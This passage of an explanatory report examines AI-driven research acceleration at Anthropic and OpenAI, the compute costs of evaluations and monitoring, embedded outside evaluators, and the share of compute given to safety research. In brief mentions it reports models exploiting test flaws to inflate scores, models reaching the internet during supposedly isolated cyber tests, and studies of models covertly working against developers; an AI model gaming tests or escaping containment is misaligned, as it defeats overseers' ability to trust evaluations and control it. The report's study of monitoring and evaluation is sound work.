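Labor and chips could instead be strict complements, like left and right shoes. The formula then becomes S = min(L, C), and the scarcer input sets the pace. A company with just enough chips to test its researchers' ideas would progress no faster with ten times the labor, because the extra ideas would have to wait for chips. If it had twice the chips it needed, automated researchers could double its pace, but any further speedup would require more chips.

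Economists use a more general formula for the cases in between:

S = (0.55·L^ρ + 0.45·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Greenblatt's formula is the case σ = 1, and strict complements are the case σ = 0. With compute fixed, the models give these rates of software progress:

| Research labor | Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | Partial complements (σ = 0.5) | Strict complements (σ = 0) |
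|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 | 1 |

If labor doubles, the first two models' predictions differ by only 6 percent, much less than the error in any current measurement, but they differ almost sixfold if labor rises a hundredfold. Two people can therefore agree on everything companies have reported so far and still expect very different results from full automation.

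The choice of model also affects whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each round takes less time than the last. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes the usual test, which depends on r, the number of times compute efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. But this test assumes that research effort grows in proportion to AI labor. With a fixed stock of chips and Greenblatt's exponents, doubling AI labor adds only 46 percent to research effort, so r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With σ = 0.5, research effort on the same chips can never rise above 2.2 times its starting level, and no value of r is enough for the loop to accelerate.

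### The evidence for a bottleneck

The main argument for a strong compute bottleneck is that good ideas depend on scale. The study of transformers and LSTMs attributed most of the efficiency gains it examined to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training compute grows. If that pattern is general, much of what analysts have counted as software progress came from building larger models, and a company couldn't repeat it with clever researchers and a fixed number of chips. However, the study extrapolated this finding to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used no more than 10¹⁸.

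Staff at the companies also report that compute is a constraint. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. An Anthropic researcher told METR that they were now limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

On the other hand, much software progress may have come from better training data, and improvements in data may depend less on scale. Researchers, or the agents that help them, might also learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments.

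If better choices doubled what a company learned from each chip-hour, the effect would be like doubling its compute without adding chips. Software progress would be 37 percent faster in Greenblatt's formula, and if compute and labor were strict complements, the cap would double.

Strict complementarity seems to understate what labor can contribute, since better planning can save compute. How far σ lies below 1 is an open question. Labor and compute have grown together, so company records can't easily separate their effects. For example, experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its compute had also grown significantly. A better test would give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve. The Epoch AI essay suggests research on this point and predicts that the bottleneck will be strong, but not strong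 enough to rule out an explosion.

### How much labor agents supply

OpenAI's November report has some of the most detailed public figures on AI research labor. According to The Rundown AI, in October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better choice of tasks could explain part of the improvement.

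The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The September report put the mid-August figure at just over $600. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. These figures don't measure the quality of the agents' work, and some researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

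A survey of 101 people at OpenAI came closer to measuring usefulness. Asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, agents multiply the workforce by about 1.7. Multiplying headcount is less valuable than multiplying speed by the same amount, so this suggests that L is below 1.7. That is closer to Greenblatt's estimate than to Kwa's, although hypothetical answers are weak evidence.

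Agents also need chips, so research labor is becoming a use of compute. Suppose agents did all the research, and their labor were proportional to the chips that ran them. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be fastest with 55 percent of the chips running agents and 45 percent running their experiments. Doubling the chips would double both inputs and therefore the rate of progress. Full automation would remove the limit that human labor places on research and make a company's total research compute even more important.

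### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of these effects inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

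Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

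The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's models had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but the scores of the unreleased models make this explanation much harder to defend.

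METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these factors. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

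Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. The public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore stronger than the public evidence for why.

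### How much of the acceleration came from chips

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the explanation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (L/C)^0.55. If AI multiplies L by K, each chip becomes more valuable, and at a constant price the company should keep adding chips until C has also grown by a factor of K. Progress then speeds up by:

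K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labor accounts for 55 percent of this increase on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent covers both effects, AI directly accounts for 44 percent of the whole acceleration (0.8 × 0.55) and extra R&D compute for 36 percent. The other 20 percent has other causes. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because compute for experiments can grow without larger training runs.

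The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The company has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from customers and training runs, and it will give up the least valuable of those uses first. If the marginal cost rises in proportion to C^η, the company stops adding chips when (L/C)^0.55 = C^η, up to a constant, and AI's direct share of the joint gain becomes (0.55 + η)/(1 + η).

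| Rise in marginal cost when compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 64% |

Some increase in cost is likely, since Anthropic paid higher prices for the short-term compute it added in the third quarter of 2026. Even a moderate increase moves AI's share from under half to more than half. The claim that compute played a large part is less sensitive to cost than the 44 percent figure.

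Greenblatt's formula offers some support for Tadepalli. If the pace of overall progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. That requires software progress to be about 2.1 times as fast. If compute stayed on its earlier trend, L would have to be about 3.8, well above what Greenblatt and Kwa estimated earlier in the year. If compute grew in step with labor, an L of 2.1 would be enough.

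Anthropic's accounts, however, suggest that compute doesn't explain faster progress. To do so, compute would have to grow faster than it did before. Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of the same months in 2025, close to the fourfold yearly growth that Josh You found since 2023, so there is little sign that total growth sped up. The share that didn't serve paying customers did rise, from at least 62 percent to at least 73 percent. If the true share rose by the same ratio, research got about 18 percent more compute than its trend, far short of a doubling. But these figures measure spending rather than chips, and the share that didn't serve paying customers includes free users and final training runs. Compute for experiments could have grown much faster than that whole category.

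The dispute is partly about what it means for AI to cause the acceleration. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli's division instead estimates how much of the acceleration would have happened if the company's R&D compute had stayed on its earlier path. A government considering limits on research compute needs to know this.

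### Why the division of chips affects risk

A company can improve its models faster by moving chips into experiments, without starting a larger training run. Suppose Anthropic had moved all the compute that served paying customers in the first half of 2026 into research. Its R&D compute would have grown by up to 37 percent, if everything else already counted as R&D. Software progress would then have been about 15 percent faster under Greenblatt's formula, or 37 percent faster if chips were the strict bottleneck. The division of compute matters more when labor is less able to replace chips.

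A company would be unlikely to give up all its revenue, but it could easily make smaller shifts that outsiders would struggle to see. These shifts wouldn't bring any model closer to the thresholds in European or Californian law, which don't count experiments on other models. Their effects could also compound, since better methods produce better agents, which then supply more research labor. Safety staff, evaluators and regulators would have less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

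An example published by OpenAI shows how quickly a developer can move chips from one research use to another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. During the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction slowed work on one model but left nearly all the chips available for other research, which is one reason some proposals would cap research compute.

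## The compute that testing and monitoring need

Evaluations often produce the kind of evidence that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra. The largest companies can easily afford most of these tests, but many outside evaluators can't.

### What an evaluation costs

If an evaluator pays for the model by the token, the cost of an evaluation is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

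Input tokens are everything the model reads, and output tokens are everything it writes, including its reasoning. Evaluators repeat each task because a model may succeed once and fail the next time.

*CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction companies' finances, is a small example. It has 40 tasks with five attempts each, and one full pass took about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. That is 49,500 input and 1,500 output tokens per attempt. According to *TraceBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices:

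- Input: 49,500 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 24.75 cents
- Output: 1,500 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.75 cents
- 200 attempts × 28.5 cents = $57

The cost depends heavily on the choice of model. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents' security skills, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna when it cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same 200 attempts would cost $2.34.

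The cost of running an agent rises steeply as it works for longer. At each step, the agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and the model reads the whole history again. If every step adds *c* tokens, *n* steps take c·n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, 50 steps take about 1.3 million input tokens and 100 steps take about 5 million. Providers reduce the cost by charging less for text that the model has recently processed (a tenth of the normal price for Opus 4.6), and a method called compaction shortens the history by replacing old steps with a short summary.

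In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published costs for much longer attempts in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The table uses these figures, and the Opus 4.6 prices for the first two rows, to calculate the cost of a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each.

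| Kind of task | Cost per attempt | Cost of 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One question (1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out) | $0.03 | $15 |
| Short agent task | $0.29 | $143 |
| Long cyber task, average attempt | $10 | $5,000 |
| Long cyber task, most expensive attempts | $60 | $30,000 |

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. Agents needed millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and would need billions for one that takes a week.

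Tests often use another model to grade the agent's answers, which adds to the cost of the agent's own tokens. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, the searches cost about $1,810 and the grading about $1,130. Some tests also need their own chips because the agent's task is to train a model.

### Published costs

The best-known public accounts come from a project at Princeton and other universities. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models across nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the total had reached about $46,000 by early 2026, and that the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks was about $800. These totals deserve some caution because *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified three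 errors in the leaderboard, which its maintainers confirmed and disclosed. The paper also notes that software that counts a call twice still produces a believable dollar figure.

In April 2026, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collected the costs of harder tests. Some of those tests used models that were already old, so the figures are a better guide to the scale of the expense than to exact current prices.

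| Test | What one agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Works through general assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research problems | $140–$840, chips only |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

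Running a benchmark once is often not enough to show how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeded in 60 percent of single attempts succeeded eight times out of eight on only 25 percent of tasks. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Anthropic spent that much on compute every nine minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026, but it could be most of a year's budget for a university group or a small nonprofit.

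### Why a score depends on the budget

Evaluations usually cap the tokens, steps or time a model can use on a task. A model that hasn't solved the task by then may lack the ability, or it may have needed a higher cap. If the ability is dangerous, a low cap can make the model look safer than it is.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the caps on five benchmarks well beyond the usual level, let the models submit many answers, and ran each task ten times. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

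| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
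| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect their high starting caps. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, it found improvements of about 25 percent on software tasks. Raising the HealthBench cap more than 600-fold, however, had almost no effect, perhaps because a model can't easily check its own answers to medical questions. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, since it rests on only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

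On Humanity's Last Exam, the higher cap added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. That feedback resembles what a hacker gets, who can see whether an attack worked, more than what is available to a doctor or lawyer who needs one reliable answer. The scoring was also generous, because one correct submission counted as success even if the model later changed its answer.

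The same number of tokens can give different scores depending on whether the evaluator spends them on one long attempt or several shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 42 percent of questions on average, while ten shorter attempts solved 61 percent, counting a question as solved if any attempt got it right. On FrontierMath the difference was only three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

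Cyber tests show why the token cap matters for safety. In the March study, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results in AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59 percent, and that results were still improving at the highest cap.

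The token budget also changes estimates of how fast AI is advancing. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the upward trend in horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher cap. AISI still uses the lower cap for some comparisons, because without it the models succeed so often that the horizon is impossible to calculate. The lower cap is reasonable for comparing models, but results obtained with it are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

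Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a serious risk. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5 percent of attempts, and each attempt costs $10. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and the average cost per success is $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200, which many criminals could afford. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may make the same mistake each time, but cost per success is still more informative than a success rate alone. Irregular and OpenAI both recommend this measure.

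More compute doesn't fix a flawed test, and spending more on a run doesn't guarantee a higher score. Hugging Face describes one agent that cost $2,828 to run on the GAIA benchmark and scored 28.5 percent, while another scored 57.6 percent for $1,686. Flaws in a test can also inflate scores. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when it excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Finding such cases takes human reviewers as well as compute.

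### Before release, during training and after release

Testing before release has a limited scope and a deadline. More chips let evaluators run more attempts at once, but can't shorten a single long attempt. Each MLE-Bench competition, for example, runs for 24 hours. Tests of dangerous abilities also need secure infrastructure. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside evaluators. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, while Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated.

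Testing a model during training multiplies the cost of testing, because the model keeps changing and tests have to be repeated. A $5,000 test on 20 saved versions of a model costs $100,000. For small models, testing can cost more than training. The research group EleutherAI released 154 versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, and later researchers noted that evaluating so many versions could have this result. For frontier models, testing costs far less relative to training, because training is so expensive. A developer can also run cheap tests often and save the expensive ones for a few versions.

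Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version come too late for some of the worst risks. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, and the model could act against the company then. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives the example of a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI models and the AI platform Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final stage, when outside evaluators usually see a model.

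After release, the cost depends on use. If a monitor reads a share *f* of all traffic and needs *r* times as much compute as the model needed to produce it, monitoring adds f·r to the compute for serving:

- A small classifier that reads everything (f = 1, r = 0.01) adds 1 percent.
- A monitor as expensive as the model itself (f = 1, r = 1) adds 100 percent.
- A small classifier that passes 1 percent of traffic to the expensive monitor adds 1% + 1% = 2 percent.

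These values are illustrative, because developers have published little about what monitoring costs them. In one measured example, the web-search test, thorough grading by several models cost 62 percent as much as the work it graded. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quotes an executive at the monitoring company Monte Carlo who says that checking an agent with another model can cost more than running the agent. Monte Carlo sells products in this area, so the executive's claim is weak evidence for a typical cost.

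Monitoring can require a lot of compute even if it adds only a small percentage to what a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic spent up to $2.4 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. Monitoring that added 2 percent would have cost up to $48 million, 150 times the cost of running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times. Monitoring also needs the most chips when customer demand is highest. A company that is short of chips at a busy hour can delay an experiment until the night, but it has to check a dangerous request before the model answers, or at least soon afterward. The company could free chips for customers by using monitors that need less compute or by checking less of the traffic, and few outsiders would notice.

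Developers also need to monitor the agents they use internally. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, so a monitor that added 10 percent to that cost would add $240 a day for the median researcher. Internal use brings in no revenue to pay for monitoring, but Apollo considers it one of the areas where the most severe risks may arise.

### Who pays and who gets access

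Company teams have the fullest access and don't pay list prices. AISI has government funding, and some developers let it test models before release. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish, which AISI would have missed if it had tested only the earlier one.

Other evaluators depend more on the companies they test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. No payment depends on the results, but contracts at the time required assessors to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. For some work, infrastructure is a bigger obstacle than money. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could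 become if a malicious user trained it further, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, because few groups outside the major companies had the necessary infrastructure.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team of six from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details about compute and training are commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't block the team's reports, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

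Unlike METR, the consulting company Accenture takes payment from Anthropic for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that this is not ideal and that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income depend less on the company it evaluates, but the evaluator would still need that company's permission to use unreleased models.

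OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run.
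- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

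Working inside a company partly solves the problem of cost for evaluators. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo the "compute needed to conduct independent testing". But they may disagree about how much is needed, and the company controls the chips. An evaluator with full access to a model but too few chips could still produce a misleadingly low score. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources. Agreeing on a fixed compute budget before testing starts would reduce this risk. None of these evaluators is primarily auditing how the company divides its compute, which would require access to different records.

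### How much testing is enough

Falling prices strengthen the case for expensive tests. A talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it reveals soon become much cheaper to use. An expensive test today therefore shows what many people will be able to afford later. If prices fall by a factor of *g* each year, an attacker with *b* dollars will be able to buy in *t* years what costs b·gᵗ today. If prices fall tenfold each year, an evaluator who wants to know what $100 will buy in two years has to spend $10,000 per task now. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw if a danger appears later.

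Falling prices also make any fixed test cheaper to repeat. That doesn't help much with the newest models, because they can attempt longer tasks, which take more tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token cap raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds two points, the next two points take another 20 million tokens, and the two after that take another 40 million.

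Delaying a release for testing can cost a large developer much more than the tokens used in the tests. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts imply revenue of about $17 billion, or nearly $190 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5 percent, each week of delay would cost about $65 million, 200 times the price of the repeated leaderboard. Customers would also wait longer for a better model, including those who would use it to find and fix security flaws. The cost of delay is a stronger reason to start testing during training and reserve enough chips to run many attempts at once than to lower token caps, which saves little money and makes the results less reliable.

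Evaluators can also run tests with less compute. For older benchmarks made up of separate questions, researchers cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best method that Hugging Face found cuts compute by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by selecting tasks of medium difficulty. This method works for ranking models, but it could remove the hardest tasks, which are often the ones that reveal a new danger. Sharing detailed records would avoid some repeated work without removing those tasks.

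AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the amount of compute beyond which a model solves no new tasks. An evaluator could stop there with some confidence. But all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's set of short cyber tasks. When a model is still improving at the end of a test, its score is a lower bound on what it can do, and a company that relies on that score to justify a release has to allow for abilities the test was too short to reveal.

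## How much compute goes to safety research

Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safer takes further research. The best public figure for the compute used in that research comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety research used about 6 percent of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026. Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its compute to a safety team, but people who knew the team's work said the company delivered far less. The two percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals and cover different kinds of work.

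### What safety researchers do with chips

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, a July 2023 plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, covers most of the main uses of compute in safety research. Researchers would use AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. They would automate the search for bad behavior and for worrying patterns inside a model, the latter being a form of interpretability. They would also deliberately train misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers don't want, to check whether their methods could detect the problem. OpenAI eventually wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it in very large numbers.

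The cost of such work varies enormously. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, using the H800 figures from earlier (8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per chip-hour, at two dollars an hour). The results are rough estimates, not reported costs.

| Work | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
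|---|---|---|---|
| Train a known flaw into an existing model | 100 million | 67 | $135 |
| Record a model's internal activity for interpretability | 10 billion | 2,200 | $4,500 |
| Pre-train a model a tenth of the size on filtered data | 1 trillion | 67,000 | $135,000 |
| Pre-train the full-sized model on filtered data | 10 trillion | 6.7 million | $13.5 million |

Real projects cost more, because researchers repeat each experiment many times and small jobs use chips inefficiently. Even so, fifty versions of the flawed model would cost less than $7,000. Only the run in the last row requires a frontier company's budget. A team might use such a run to test whether removing text about weapons from the training data makes a large model safer without making it less useful.

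AI agents are the other large expense. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. If 100 safety researchers each used that much on 250 days a year, their agents would cost $60 million, more than the cost of four full-sized training runs. The researchers could also find work for more agents than that.

Some safety research requires a frontier model but not frontier-scale compute. For example, tracing how the newest model produces an answer requires its parameters but relatively few chips. Anthropic has long held that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. The company has an interest in that view because it helps justify building such systems, but the view is right about some problems. A small model may never detect that it is being tested, so researchers can't use it to study how a capable model behaves when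 it does.

Other work can start on small models. For example, researchers can develop a method for detecting planted flaws in a small model and then test it on a large one. They need the second test because safety methods may work differently at larger scale, as capability methods do. Some safety work also uses compute after the research is over. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group, notes that some research agendas need large amounts of compute in advance, while others need it whenever a model runs, for example to improve monitoring.

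### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI announced its plan together with a new team, Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligent AI. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

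OpenAI's 20 percent pledge applied to the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI also didn't promise all of this compute to its Superalignment team. It called the team its main bet in basic research and expected many other teams to contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how the company would calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

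About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

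Most of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company's safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model.

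Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several of them, and Leike's public statement supports their main point. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less certain. The team lasted only ten months of the four years, and OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute near the end. That doesn't explain why managers refused the team's requests when it had far less compute than the 20 percent promise called for on any reading except the slowest schedule.

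### Anthropic's 6 percent

Others have proposed larger shares. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. These budgets cover salaries as well as chips. Suppose a company spends $70 of every $100 of its R&D budget on compute and $30 on staff and other costs. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute, or $4.20, the company would have to spend about $29 of the $30 for staff and other costs on safety to reach a third. In practice, it would have to give safety much more compute.

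On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published its own estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic left out any work that advanced both safety and capability, along with the compute for its safety classifiers, and called the estimate conservative. It also said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the percentage doesn't measure its total effort on safety.

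Safety research used about 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI, twice its overall share. Its share of the compute for all other R&D, including large training runs, must therefore have been below 6 percent. This fits the cost estimates above, in which a safety team can spend heavily on agents without needing a large training run.

The number covers only one week, which Anthropic chose, and a single large training run starting or ending could change it noticeably. Anthropic called its measurements prototypes and acknowledged that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose to measure compute because it shows where developers are focusing their efforts and because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs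 to research.

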